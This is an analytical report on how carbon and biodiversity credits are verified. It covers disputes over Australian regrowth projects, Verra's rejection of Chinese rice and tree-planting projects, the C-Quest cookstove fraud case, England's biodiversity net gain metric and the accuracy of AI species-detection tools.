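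The two sides also disagree about what counts as passing. Brack's first review sampled about 19 small cells in each project, took the highest canopy reading from 2020 to 2022 and tested whether the project's average exceeded 7.5%. Under the guidelines, each 100-hectare cell has to pass on recent data. If half of a project's cells have 2% canopy and half have 16%, the average is 9% and the project passes Brack's test, although half its cells could fail the test in the guidelines. Brack answered that he had separately reviewed the regulator's cell-by-cell checks and found them competent, but his report gives no results that would let a reader confirm this.

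Publishing the transects would settle much of the argument about measurement, if the release included their coordinates, their dates and the reason for choosing each point. Anyone could then test the national maps and the developers' maps against the same field data. Researchers would also need earlier measurements of the same spots, or records of tree sizes that distinguish old trees from young ones, to find out whether canopy has grown. Publishing every past version of the credited boundaries, with the results for each cell, would show how many projects passed because trees grew and how many passed because the developer removed land from the credited area.

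### Whether the projects caused the growth

Even accurate canopy measurements would not show whether the projects caused the change in canopy. The trees respond strongly to rain. Canopy on the credited land peaked in the wet periods around 2000, 2011 and 2022 and fell in the droughts between them. Evans wrote that in most cells the latest peak was not materially above the earlier two, which suggests that old trees were regaining leaves. Existing trees can also grow enough for woodland to be reclassified as forest. Australia gained 28 million hectares of forest in 30 years, according to ANU Fenner School's *Every year in Australia, nature grows 8 new trees for you*, probably because most of the trees were already there and grew.

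As with the matched controls for deforestation projects, the answer depends on finding good comparison land. Moore and colleagues criticise the 2024 study's strips of neighbouring land, which ranged from 4% to 926% of the size of the credited area beside them. Some of that land might be too poor to grow forest and some might already be forest, which could bias the result in either direction. They also object that the study treated each year's change as independent and included few observations of projects more than ten years old. If trees grow slowly at first, such a sample would understate the projects' eventual effect.

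The non-compliance study had already dealt with several of these problems. It paired each project cell with a nearby cell that had a similar canopy history since 1990, and its model allowed for repeated measurements of the same cell and for similarities between neighbours. Canopy grew slightly faster in project cells. The extra growth between 2012 and 2023 was roughly one percentage point of canopy, after converting from the model's logarithmic scale.

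Canopy grew significantly faster than on comparison land in 49 projects and significantly slower in 36, with no clear difference in the other 31. Reducing grazing seems unlikely to slow tree growth in so many places, so local differences that the matching missed probably explain much of the variation in both directions. The researchers matched cells only on canopy, so they could have missed differences in soil, fire and past land management. The study is therefore good evidence that the average effect is small, but weak evidence about any particular project.

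Brack's reviews don't test whether the projects caused the regrowth. He looked at invoices and other records that landholders had built fences or removed feral animals, but these aren't evidence that the trees needed either to grow. He also treats tall, dense vegetation on neighbouring land as a reason to be confident that a project can reach forest cover. It is reasonable evidence that the land can support forest, but if the neighbours had no project and grazed as before, it is also evidence that forest would have grown without the project.

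To establish what caused the regrowth, developers would have to release dated records of fencing, livestock numbers and feral animal control for each credited area. Researchers would also need canopy measurements of the same quality for similar land outside the projects. If canopy began to increase faster on the project side of many fences soon after the livestock left, but not on the other side, reduced grazing would be the likely cause. If canopy increased with the rain on both sides, the credits would have paid for growth caused by rainfall.

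Almost none of the field data is currently public. Since April 2023, the law has allowed the regulator to publish the location of credited areas, which made the satellite studies possible. Evans says the law still prevents the regulator from publishing developers' field data, and that developers choose not to release the data themselves. Brack's report also treats the audit measurements as confidential, and leaves the most isolated projects off its map so that readers can't identify them. Developers can share data when they want to, since Moore and colleagues published the figures behind their lidar comparison.

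Official reviews have supported the scheme. One led by the former chief scientist Ian Chubb found the method sound in 2022, and the national audit office judged the scheme's administration "largely effective" in 2024. Macintosh and his colleagues say that neither systematically analysed data on regrowth. The Climate Change Authority's *2026 Review of the Carbon Credits (Carbon Farming Initiative) Act 2011* (2026) again called the scheme "fundamentally sound". It also recommended giving buyers clearer and more reusable information about individual projects, while protecting commercial confidentiality. A bill on the scheme's integrity and transparency was still a proposal when the review appeared.

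## Checking boundaries, documents and farming practice

Both sides in the Australian dispute agreed on which land they were arguing about. Most checks start earlier, with whatever the developer submits: a boundary file, a description of what farmers do, photographs, permits and survey forms. Even a model that interprets satellite images perfectly will give the wrong answer if the boundary file marks the wrong field, and satellite images cannot show whether an official signed a permit.

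An auditor should check the boundary first, because every later use of imagery depends on it. The auditor should next look for evidence that the activity took place inside the boundary, and then that the developer's own pictures show that land on the stated date. To check permits and survey answers, someone has to go back to the office or household that supposedly gave them.

| What the developer submits | Independent evidence | What that evidence cannot settle |
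|---|---|---|
| Boundary file | Maps of land cover, roads and other projects | Whether the developer may use the land |
| Account of the activity | Satellite archive from before and after the start | Why people changed what they did |
| Drone images | Satellite image of the same place and date | Changes too small for the satellite to show |
| Permits | The office named on the permit | Whether the project saved any carbon |
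| Survey forms | Repeat visits to a fresh sample of households | What households did before the project |

### Where the land is

Some implausible boundaries are easy to spot without a site visit. Some reforestation projects give a whole district as their planting site, and others give a perfect circle. *A Global Dataset of Location Data Integrity-Assessed Reforestation Efforts* (John, Allotey and colleagues, 2025) compiles records of 1,289,068 planting sites from 45,628 projects and scores each site on ten tests. A site loses a point if, for example, it overlaps another site, almost exactly matches an administrative area, or already had forest on at least 20% of its area at planting. It also loses points if it contains too many roads or buildings, or too much long-standing cropland.

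Among sites with mapped outlines, 79% failed at least one test. Fifteen percent of projects had no machine-readable location. Sites located only by a point all failed too, but the researchers had drawn a circle around each point, and the tests are designed to fail circles.

The 79% figure makes the boundaries look worse than they are. People examined satellite images of 250 sites that had each failed at least one test, and judged that 225 of the outlines captured the planting area accurately. The results show what an auditor would gain by investigating only sites below a given score.

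| Sites to investigate | Number of sites | Wrong outlines among them | Share of all 25 wrong outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 6 or lower | 8 | 7 | 28% |
| Score of 8 or lower | 136 | 20 | 80% |
| Score of 9 or lower | 250 | 25 | 100% |

A very low score is a good reason to suspect a boundary, but most wrong boundaries don't score that low. Investigating every site that scores 8 or lower finds most of the wrong boundaries, but also produces 116 false alarms. These figures are uncertain because a random sample of 250 sites should have included about 50 with a perfect score, and this sample had none.

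The biggest 1% of sites account for about 90% of the mapped area, and most of the largest are administrative areas or near-perfect circles. Someone may have entered a whole district because a form asked for a location, so the outlines aren't evidence of fraud. But they make it impossible to check the planting by satellite, since nobody can tell which part of the area to look at.

Even when a project's boundary is correct, forest maps are poor at confirming that trees have grown. John and colleagues report that the worldwide forest-change map has a false-positive rate of about 24% for forest gain. It also misses about 26% of real gain overall and about 52% in tropical forest, so if it shows no new trees on a tropical site, that is weak evidence that nobody planted any.

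In images of planting sites, average greenness rose from 0.39 at planting to 0.47 five years later on a standard index with a maximum of 1, but it rose by a similar amount in the 500 metres around the sites. Some sites were already above 0.60 at planting, which indicates dense forest. Planting dates are unreliable because some organisations record the registration date or the start of crediting instead. An auditor who relies on the wrong planting date could mistake old trees for new ones.

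### How a satellite sees a flooded field

Rice projects depend on a practice that is easier to see. Microbes in a flooded paddy feed on organic matter and release methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Draining the field from time to time interrupts them and can cut emissions by up to half. A project that persuades farmers to do this earns credits according to

credits = area × (emissions per hectare under the old practice − emissions per hectare under the new one)

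with the methane converted into an equivalent amount of CO2. Imagine a project that claims 1,000 hectares, with emissions falling from 6 tonnes per hectare to 3, for 3,000 credits a season. If only 800 hectares are really paddy, and farmers were already draining half of that, the project has changed 400 hectares and saved 1,200 tonnes. The developer can reach the higher figure without misreporting any methane measurement.

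Optical satellites can detect flooding because water absorbs near-infrared light, while leaves reflect it strongly. A newly flooded field looks dark at those wavelengths. But the growing rice soon hides the water, and clouds often block the satellite's view.

Radar works through cloud, but an analyst needs to know how far the rice has grown to judge whether a field is flooded. Calm open water reflects the radar pulse away from the satellite, so a flooded field looks dark before the stems emerge. Once stems stand in the water, part of the pulse bounces off the water, then off the stems and back to the satellite, so a flooded field can look bright. Draining the field weakens that double bounce. Even when the growth stage is known, wind or a dense canopy can make the signal hard to interpret.

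Satellites can also miss a drainage that happens between passes. If a farmer drains a field for five days and the satellite passes every 12 days, it has a 5 in 12, or 42%, chance of catching the drainage. With three such drainages at unrelated times, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (7/12)³, or 80%. A single field that never appears dry is therefore weak evidence of a false claim, but it would be strong evidence against a developer who claimed to have drained thousands of fields if almost none of them ever appeared dry.

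This check is hard to game because the developer can't alter archived satellite images. Free optical images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 go back to 2015, so an analyst can often see how farmers managed water before a project began.

### Thirty-seven rejected projects

Verra had registered 37 rice projects in China under a method taken from a United Nations carbon scheme. It suspended them in February 2023 over concerns about how they had applied the rules, and permanently barred the method the following month. It then hired Mantle Labs, a remote-sensing and AI company, to test five of the projects.

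For the test, Mantle Labs used satellite images and its own models to identify flooding at several stages of rice growth (Verra, 2023). It compared the results with the project documents and boundary files that auditors had approved, checking the project area and the drainage practices before and after the projects started. Verra chose the five projects to cover the range of developers, their representatives and auditors, and later extended the work to more projects. In October 2023 it discussed the general findings with everyone involved, but it gave the findings on individual projects only to the parties concerned. Verra's announcement contains no accuracy figures for the models, so outsiders can't judge how often the models classified flooded fields as dry.

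In August 2024 Verra rejected all 37 projects. It had already issued 4.56 million credits to 25 of them, or 0.43% of all the credits it had ever issued. The review found that developers had overstated project areas and had too little evidence of either the old farming practice or the new one. They had also failed to show that the change would not have happened without the project, a requirement known as additionality. According to Verra, the remote sensing supported these conclusions, so the decision did not rest on the AI analysis alone.

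The review also faulted the classification of projects as small-scale. Climate Home News' *Verra axing of Shell's rice-farming carbon credits in China fuels integrity fears* explains that small projects could use simplified procedures and avoid stricter checks. A developer who presented a large scheme as several small ones would face less scrutiny for the same number of credits.

Reporters found more direct evidence by interviewing farmers. Ten of the projects were in Anhui province, where the agricultural company Hefei Luyu had worked with a Shanghai consultancy now named Search CO2. The oil company Shell became the ten projects' authorised representative in late 2021. The consultancy had told Verra that more than 16,000 farmers joined the project in the city of Tongcheng, and that cement ditches for the new irrigation were ready by early 2018. Reporters from Dialogue Earth, Climate Home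 News' partner on *How Shell greenwashed gas with sham Chinese carbon credits*, spoke to a farmer there who had never heard of the project and said the government built the ditches in 2023. A farmer in another project area said his village still used mud channels.

The Tongcheng farmer also said that local officials had promoted intermittent flooding because water was scarce, and that it hadn't caught on widely because it lowered yields. If he was right, satellite images might have shown some drained fields in Tongcheng, which would have seemed to support a project that had nothing to do with the draining.

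The reporters interviewed only three farmers, a very small sample for schemes of this size. Letters from local government are better evidence. Ecoptima, a risk-analysis company, contacted more than 70 authorities across China. The project documents had named agricultural bureaus as the main managers of construction, but Tongcheng's agriculture bureau replied that it was not part of the project, had authorised no company to develop it and held no records of it. The bureau wrote in July 2024, a month before Verra announced the rejections, so it is less likely to have been distancing itself from a failed scheme.

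### How the projects passed their audits

Four auditing firms had approved the projects. Verra told Climate Home News that the firms could not fully explain how they had verified the developers' information "independently and objectively". It also said that China's Covid restrictions had made site visits impossible. Even without visits, the auditors could have checked archived satellite images and telephoned the agriculture bureaus.

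A desk audit can easily become a check that documents are consistent with one another. The consultancy had submitted nearly identical documents for the different Anhui projects, so such a check would have found them consistent. Developers had also chosen their own auditors. More than 200 other Chinese rice projects were waiting for registration when Verra stopped the process.

Verra gave the four firms 15 days to produce a plan for preventing similar failures. It later judged their responses inadequate and suspended them. *Verra cancels four tree planting projects in China* (reddmonitor, 2025) dates the suspension to March 2025. Verra's *Suspension of VVBs Involved in Rice Cultivation Projects in China* bars China Classification Society Certification Company, China Quality Certification Center and CTI Certification from auditing any farming or forestry project for Verra. For the German firm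 TÜV Nord Cert, the ban covers only projects in China. Projects that had hired these firms must pay for a new audit, even if their developers did nothing wrong. Each firm can return once it has corrected the faults and met Verra's requirements for reinstatement.

### Whether the pictures come from the site

Some verification schemes would let landowners submit drone images, which show much more detail than most satellite images. Santamaria and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a landowner could deceive such a scheme without editing the images themselves. An owner whose land is half forest could send pictures of a neighbour's land, where forest covers 80%. An owner who had just logged could send pictures from an earlier flight and change the date.

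Their proposed defence, TrueBranch, compares each drone image with a satellite image of the stated place and time. They first tried two simple measures of similarity on ten images. One was the average squared difference between pixels, and the other compared features that a neural network had learned from satellite scenes. Neither reliably separated true images from false ones. The drone images resembled one another more than they resembled the satellite images, which had lower resolution and were generally darker.

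TrueBranch would therefore learn its own measure of distance from sets of three images: a satellite image S, a true drone image T and a false one F. The standard training rule for this approach is to reduce

loss = max(0, distance(S, T) − distance(S, F) + margin)

If the true image starts at a distance of 0.9 from the satellite image, the false one starts at 1.0, and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.4. Training changes the model until the loss falls to zero, which happens when the true image is closer than the false one by at least the margin, for example at distances of 0.3 and 1.0. A registry could then reject any drone image whose distance from the satellite image was above 0.6.

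Santamaria and colleagues proposed this method but reported no detection rate, so it is of interest as an early description of the problem. The method might also miss an old drone picture taken before a light thinning, because their satellite images had pixels 4 metres wide and might not show the change.

### Approvals that no one could confirm

Satellite images could not show whether local authorities had authorised four tree-planting projects in Guizhou, in south-western China. The projects covered about 130,000 hectares, based on the areas reddmonitor lists. In November 2024 Verra opened a review after a complaint that the authorities might not have authorised the projects and that the approval documents might be false. The auditors could not confirm that the authorities had approved the projects, or that the documents from the developer, Guizhou Baiheng Fertiliser, were authentic. Verra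 (2025) announced on 12 December that it had rejected all four projects, for which it had already issued 4.42 million credits. Buyers had already used 3.1 million of these.

An office can lose its records, so a document that cannot be authenticated may still be genuine. A perfect satellite survey could have found young forest on every hectare even if the approvals were false. Permission can also affect how much carbon a company can claim, because if a government planted the trees for its own reasons, the company has stored no additional carbon.

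The auditors in Guizhou were CTI and TÜV Nord, which had both also approved rice projects that were later rejected. Verra now requires auditors to independently confirm every government approval for a Chinese project and to send Verra the evidence. This only works if auditors find the government office's contact details themselves, because a developer who forges a permit can also supply a false telephone number.

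At the same time, Verra put 35 more Chinese projects, which had received 14.2 million credits in total, on hold and began reviewing them. It also announced a separate review of ten projects that had already left its registry with 7.1 million credits issued. Verra (2026) reports that it had reinstated 16 of the 35 by 30 September 2026. For the first eight reinstated, the local authorities confirmed their approval and auditors supplied government-approved project designs.

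The 16 reinstated projects had received about 6.5 million credits, a little under half of the total for the 35. Verra's notice gives no outcome for the other 19 or for the ten that withdrew. These results don't predict the rest, because a review ends sooner when an official readily confirms an approval than when nobody can find a record of one. Reinstatement settles only whether a project had permission, and doesn't mean that anyone has measured its carbon again.

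### Cookstoves and altered surveys

The best-documented allegations of fabrication concern household cookstoves, which satellites cannot monitor. C-Quest Capital, an American developer, distributed efficient stoves in Africa and Southeast Asia. Its credits depended on household surveys of how much fuel people saved and how many stoves still worked. In October 2024, federal prosecutors charged its founder and former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and its head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami, with fraud.

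According to the indictment summarised in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), surveys in Malawi and Zambia in August 2021 found about half the savings the company had expected. Goswami allegedly wrote that the only option left was to "revise" the results. The executives then allegedly agreed to change the data and had an outsider fill in survey forms to match.

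Prosecutors also allege that employees repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the survey samples and then reported them as working. This is source manipulation, like drying a field before a soil measurement, and it can be very profitable when a small sample represents a large population. Suppose a developer has installed 10,000 stoves, of which 6,000 still work, and surveys 100 of them. Workers find 40 broken stoves and fix 30. The developer can then report that 90% work and claim credits for 9,000 stoves, 3,000 more than without the repairs. An auditor who visited the same 100 kitchens afterwards would also find 90 working stoves.

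Prosecutors learned of the conduct from the company, which reported it voluntarily before it was public. They decided not to charge the company, citing its cooperation and its agreement to cancel as many credits as it had improperly obtained. The former chief operating officer, Jason Steele, pleaded guilty and is cooperating with prosecutors. The CFTC (2024), the US commodity trading regulator, brought a parallel civil case against Newcombe and settled with the company and Steele. Verra acknowledges in its *C-Quest Capital Statement* that Newcombe sat on its board until the end of 2023.

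Newcombe and Goswami deny wrongdoing (Down To Earth's *Discredited again*) and are presumed innocent. A judge delayed their trial in December 2024 because Newcombe was having cancer treatment (Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024)). The latest step on record is from August 2025, when a judge refused a government request to speed up the case against Newcombe (Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case* (2025)). In August 2026, Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* listed nothing later than the indictment, but it also omits the 2024 delay, so it is weak evidence of the case's current status.

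### Replacing worthless credits

Companies have often used credits by the time a registry finds that they are worthless. Shell retired more than a million of the rice credits in January 2024, while Verra was still reviewing them. To remedy this, Verra makes the developer replace the excess credits by cancelling an equal number of others.

Verra (2025) set out who owed what for the rice projects, and Climate Home News' *House of cards* (2025) reported the replacements that followed.

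| Company | Projects | Excess credits | Replacements reported by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitol (China) and Timing Carbon | 5 | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| Search CO2 | 10 | 2,220,000 | None |
| Hefei Luyu | 10 | 1,860,000 | 960,000, all from other rejected rice projects |

Vitol and Timing Carbon had only represented the developers, and Verra did not sanction them. Verra suspended Search CO2's account and threatened to close it. Hefei Luyu never had an account because Shell acted for it. Shell and Hefei Luyu ended their agreement on 11 September 2024, less than two weeks after Verra asked for compensation. Verra said such business arrangements were outside its control. In Climate Home News' *Shell dodges paying compensation for sham carbon credits in China* (2025), the lawyer and economist Danny Cullenward replied that leaving the agreement did not free Shell from obligations it had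 already taken on. Shell has said it did not manage or operate the projects.

The 960,000 replacements came from four other rice projects that Verra had rejected on the same day. Verra had left their unused credits active, and an account holder who asked to remain anonymous requested the cancellation. Shell had offered the same credits for sale in 2024, according to its filings, but Climate Home News could not confirm that Shell was the account holder. Verra said its rules allow any active credit to serve as a replacement, and that the four source projects must still make up for their own excess.

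Suppose Project A has issued 100 worthless credits, all of which buyers have used, and Project B has issued another 100 worthless credits, which nobody has used. Cancelling B's credits to compensate for A's prevents anyone from using B's to justify new emissions, which is worth doing. But it does nothing about the 100 tonnes that A's buyers have already emitted and claimed to offset, even though the registry now records A's credits as compensated for. The accounts balance only if B's developer later supplies 100 good credits. The company behind the four rice projects has stopped responding to Verra.

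Verra could avoid this by voiding unused credits as soon as it rejected a project. A trader who had bought them in good faith would then lose money, and might have no realistic way to recover it from the developer. That is a real objection, but leaving the credits active passes the loss to later buyers and harms the atmosphere.

Excess credits are also hard to replace when the registry can no longer penalize the developer. A registry can usually recover them by withholding future credits. CarbonPlan's *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting* (2025) explains that this failed with Kariba, a forest project in Zimbabwe whose forecast had exaggerated the threat to the forest. The developer had withdrawn Kariba from the registry, so Verra had no future credits to withhold and no account to sanction. CarbonPlan estimated that replacing at least 10 million excess credits would cost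 around $37 million, even at the low price of the worst-rated forest credits. Verra had less than $24 million in net assets at the start of 2025.

C-Quest, by contrast, had to satisfy prosecutors. Verra reviewed 22 of the company's cookstove projects, found 5,004,915 excess credits and cancelled the same number at the company's request.

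## Verifying biodiversity gains

A registry can cancel one carbon credit to make up for another because a tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. Biodiversity has no equivalent unit, so a pond with newts can't substitute for a wood with bats. Even within one group of animals, the result depends on what is measured. *Rarity is a more reliable indicator of land-use impacts* compared soil invertebrates under forest, grassland and crops. The number of species differed significantly between land uses, and measures of rarity showed the largest and most consistent declines on intensively farmed land. The "effective" number of species, which gives scarce species less weight, showed no significant difference.

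Biodiversity markets define their units using things they can measure, usually the area and condition of a habitat and sometimes the presence of indicator species. Someone has to choose how to weight these measures, including how many hectares of meadow are worth a hectare of woodland.

*Early outcomes of England's new biodiversity offset market* distinguishes compulsory markets, where buyers need units to meet a legal requirement, from voluntary ones such as Australia's Nature Repair Market. In a compulsory market, a builder who must replace what a project destroys can gain by understating the loss or overstating the replacement. A voluntary seller destroys nothing, so the temptation is to exaggerate the improvement.

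### England's biodiversity metric

Since early 2024, England has required most new building projects to leave biodiversity at least 10% higher than before and to secure the gain for 30 years. The official formula is in Defra's *Statutory biodiversity metric (including small sites)* (2023), in which the environment department calls the units a "proxy measure for biodiversity value". For land as it stands,

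units = area in hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness depends on habitat type and runs from 0 for land with no biodiversity value to 8 for highly threatened habitats. Condition is 1 for poor, 2 for moderate and 3 for good. Strategic significance runs from 1 to 1.15, depending on whether the location matters to local plans for nature.

One hectare of medium distinctiveness (4) in moderate condition (2), in an ordinary location, is worth 8 units, so a builder who owes a 10% gain must end up with 8.8. If the survey wrongly records the condition as poor, the hectare is worth 4 units and the required total falls to 4.4. A builder who delivers exactly 4.4 units is credited with a 10% gain, even though that is 45% below the true baseline of 8.

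Distinctiveness is harder to adjust because the metric fixes a score for each habitat type, but the surveyor still decides which type is there. Recording a medium-distinctiveness grassland as a low one (score 2) also halves its value. It loosens the replacement rules too, because a medium habitat must be replaced by one of the same broad type or of higher distinctiveness, while almost any habitat can replace a low one. With both errors, the hectare is recorded as worth 2 units, a quarter of its true value.

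The local council reviews the calculation, but the builder usually hires the ecologist who does the survey. This is the same conflict of interest as a carbon developer paying its auditor. Grassland condition is partly a matter of judgement and varies with the season, so a low score doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

Promised habitat gets two further multipliers. The first is for difficulty and ranges from 1 for habitats that are easy to create down to 0.1 for the hardest. The second is for delay and falls by 3.5% a year, so habitat that takes n years to reach its target condition counts for 0.965ⁿ of its value, with a floor of 0.32. Units created away from the building site count for 0.75 of their value if they are in a neighbouring area and 0.5 if they are further away.

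Suppose the builder destroys the whole hectare and pays a farmer to turn cropland into medium-distinctiveness grassland, which is easy to create and should reach moderate condition in five years. Each hectare of new grassland is worth 4 × 2 × 0.837 = 6.7 units. The cropland was already worth 2 units per hectare, so the gain is 4.7 units per hectare.

| | Condition recorded correctly | Condition recorded as poor |
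|---|---|---|
| Units required | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Cropland to convert nearby (hectares) | 1.87 | 0.94 |
| In a neighbouring area | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Further away | 3.75 | 1.87 |

Promising better habitat also reduces the amount of land the farmer needs. If the farmer promises good condition in ten years instead, each hectare gains 6.4 units, so 1.4 hectares nearby would be enough. The multipliers account for the delay and for the risk that management works less well than hoped, but not for the risk that nobody carries it out.

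Location can account for a large share of a reported gain. Where the work matches a measure mapped in the local nature recovery strategy, the builder enters 1 for strategic significance before the work and 1.15 afterwards. Improving the example hectare from moderate to good over ten years raises it from 8 units to 10.8 if the habitat is easy to improve, and the location bonus raises that to 12.4. More than a third of the reported gain therefore comes from location. The bonus has a sensible purpose, to steer work towards places where habitats can join up, but it doesn't represent extra habitat.

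Small developments can use a simpler tool that needs no ecologist and sets most existing habitats at moderate condition, which removes the incentive to understate a meadow's condition. However, *Calculate biodiversity value with the statutory biodiversity metric*, the government's guide, lets builders choose either tool unless the site has protected species or most kinds of priority habitat (habitats on a national conservation list). The simple tool gives a meadow 8 units whether its condition is good or poor, while the full tool gives 12 for good condition and 4 for poor. A builder who tries both can lawfully submit the lower baseline.

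An owner could also damage the land before the survey. Under the Environment Act 2021, if someone has degraded a site without planning permission since 30 January 2020, the baseline is its value before the damage. Archived satellite images can show when a wood disappeared, but they are much less useful for showing that a meadow used to have more flowers.

### What builders promised and delivered

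Several councils adopted similar rules before the national law. In *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain*, Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2021) collected the assessments submitted to six of these councils over about a year. The plans would reduce the area of non-urban habitat by 34%, in exchange for smaller areas of better habitat years later. About 95% of the promised biodiversity units were on or beside the building site and would be managed by the builder. Because the study examined only plans, it shows what the metric allowed but not whether the promised habitat was created.

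Enforcement is weakest for these on-site units. A national register records off-site gains, but councils have to follow up most on-site promises themselves, and planning enforcement in England is discretionary. Emily Rampling and colleagues (2024) estimated that these gaps put 27% of all units in their sample of early-adopter plans at high risk of non-compliance.

*Lost Nature* (2024), a report for the campaign group Wild Justice, suggests what happens without checks. Its researchers visited 42 new housing estates to look for the ecological features required by planning permissions. They found 53% of these features, or 34% excluding street trees. Three-quarters of the bird and bat boxes were missing. The permissions predate the national rules, and a missing bat box isn't the same as a missing biodiversity unit, so the results don't give a failure rate for the current scheme. But they do show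 that builders often ignored conditions that a non-expert could have checked on a site visit.

Offsets have a mixed record elsewhere too. A 2019 global review, also led by zu Ermgassen, found that about a third of the policies and individual offsets it examined had achieved no net loss, mainly in wetlands. Most of the underlying studies measured area, which is weak evidence of how species fared.

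### Whether the units track wildlife

In *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity*, Cicely Marshall and colleagues (2024) surveyed 24 English sites and compared the results with the sites' scores. They found a relationship for plants, but not for birds or butterflies. Natalie Duffus and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about insects and other invertebrates in *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*. Scores would be expected to match plants best, because surveyors use vegetation to identify a habitat and judge its condition. With 24 sites, Marshall and colleagues could easily have missed a weak relationship with birds, but probably not a strong one.

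There is still a good case for the metric. *How England got to mandatory biodiversity net gain* records that in 2018 and 2019 Network Rail, Highways England, Transport for London and others each had their own calculator or toolkit. A single compulsory formula stops builders from choosing whichever method suits them, as carbon developers did with baselines. It is also cheap, and a council officer can repeat the arithmetic. Butterfly counts, by contrast, vary with the weather and the observer's skill.

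The metric also shows developers, early enough to change a design, how many units they must find if they destroy habitat. In an example from the government's guide, a developer must find 22 units to build on a site's woodland but only 8.8 to build on its grassland. In its April announcement, *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026), Defra projects that the policy will prevent 6,000 to 10,000 hectares of habitat loss a year. This projection comes from the department responsible for the policy, but the incentive it relies on is real and works even if the units don't measure butterflies. The poor correlation between units and wildlife matters much more when someone offers the units as evidence that wildlife has recovered.

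### The rules in late 2026

The government narrowed the scheme in August 2026. The current list of exemptions in the official guide *Biodiversity net gain* includes:

- sites of 0.2 hectares or less
- projects that affect less than 25 square metres of habitat and less than 5 metres of hedgerow or similar (the "de minimis" exemption)
- temporary developments with permission for five years or less

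None of the three applies if the work reduces the value of priority habitat on the site. People who build their own homes no longer have a separate exemption for new applications. Small developments still in the scheme can now use off-site units without first trying to create habitat on-site, according to the department's July announcement, *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026).

Defra argues that the changes focus effort on large developments, where the most habitat is at stake. Bristol Tree Forum's *Small sites, big losses* (2026) estimates that the 0.2-hectare exemption covers roughly half of all development sites, based on 505 gain plans and 320 metric calculations from 59 planning authorities. The two positions are compatible because the exempt sites make up much less than half the land.

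Major infrastructure projects have also had to deliver a 10% biodiversity gain since 2 November 2026, as Defra's *Biodiversity net gain* (2026) explains. Their baseline covers only the habitats that the work affects, not the whole site, so the developer has a reason to define "affected" narrowly.

In the Budget of 28 October, the government announced another exemption, for housing on brownfield (previously developed) land of up to 1.5 hectares. Franklin (2026), in *Bad news for bumblebees in the Budget*, objects that some brownfield sites are rich in flowers and support threatened species such as the shrill carder bee. The bird charity RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) says that around 86% of planning applications claimed an exemption in the scheme's first year, more than half of them under de minimis. According to the RSPB, builders widely abuse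 the de minimis exemption because they declare their own eligibility. The percentages don't measure this abuse, because many applications really do destroy no habitat. According to Planning Portal's *Changes to biodiversity net gain exemptions in 2026* (2026), the national application website has since August asked applicants to state why they qualify and consider what evidence they may need.

The 0.2-hectare limit is easier to check than a claim about habitat, but it gives builders a reason to redraw the site boundary. The limit applies to the whole area inside the boundary on the application, including concrete. A builder with 0.22 hectares could leave out a strip of garden, and one with 0.4 hectares might apply for each half separately if the council allowed it. As with forest clearings in Brazil, a new cluster of sites just below the limit would suggest that builders were doing this.

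Planning policy published in August appeared to discourage councils from asking for biodiversity gains above 10%. The Lifescape Project, a campaign group that threatened legal action, reports in *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government* that ministers have since confirmed councils can ask for more. Defra also plans to move the metric from spreadsheets to an online service and to change how it treats distance and urban habitats.

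### What AI can identify

Species data could address part of the criticism of habitat scores, and AI has made this data much cheaper to collect. But AI has also introduced errors that depend heavily on how people set up the equipment.

Satellite habitat maps are the least suited to England's metric. Zander Venter and colleagues (2022) tested three global land-cover maps with 10-metre pixels and found overall accuracies of 65%, 72% and 75%. These maps separate broad classes such as trees, crops and grass, but the metric also requires a grassland's type and condition, which can depend on a few plant species. For now, imagery is better for confirming that a promised wood or pond exists than for scoring its biodiversity value.

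Camera traps photograph passing animals, and AI models such as Google's SpeciesNet, released in 2025, identify the species. In its makers' tests, SpeciesNet was right about 94.5% of the time when it named a species. Accuracy can be much lower in places a model wasn't trained on. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Sara Beery and colleagues trained a model on camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest. The model misclassified 19% of new pictures from the camera positions used in training and 41% of those from new positions. Models have improved since then, but a project in a new forest should still test a model on its own pictures before relying on it.

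Sound recorders cover more species than cameras because they pick up birds, frogs and insects calling out of view. BirdNET, a widely used bird identification model, scored 0.79 out of 1 on recordings of single species when its makers published it in 2021. On ordinary soundscapes, where birds call over one another and the wind, it scored 0.41 on a measure that counts both false alarms and missed birds but penalises false alarms more. The two scores use different formulas, so the gap between them only roughly shows how much harder soundscapes are.

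Animals also leave DNA in water and soil. Jeremy Biggs and colleagues (2015) tested ponds for the DNA of great crested newts, a protected species that often delays building in England. In ponds that had newts, professionals' samples tested positive 99.3% of the time and volunteers' samples 91.3%. This test detects only one species at a time. Surveys that look for hundreds of species at once must match each fragment of DNA to a reference library, and can't identify species that the library lacks. Rivers can also carry DNA downstream, so a project can get credit for animals that live upstream of it. Kristy Deiner and Florian Altermatt (2014) detected DNA from lake animals about 12 km down a Swiss river.

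### More recording, more species

Even a very accurate model will report species that aren't there if it processes enough data. Suppose a model can identify 30 species that are absent from a forest, and each sound clip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a false detection of each one. After 10,000 clips, each absent species has a 63% chance of being reported at least once, so the survey lists about 19 of them. After 20,000 clips, the chance is 86% and the survey lists about 26. A developer who leaves the recorders out twice as long for the second survey would therefore appear to have gained seven species. An index that gives rare species more weight would make this worse, because falsely reported species are mostly recorded once or twice. Requiring an expert to confirm every species new to the site would remove most of the false reports.

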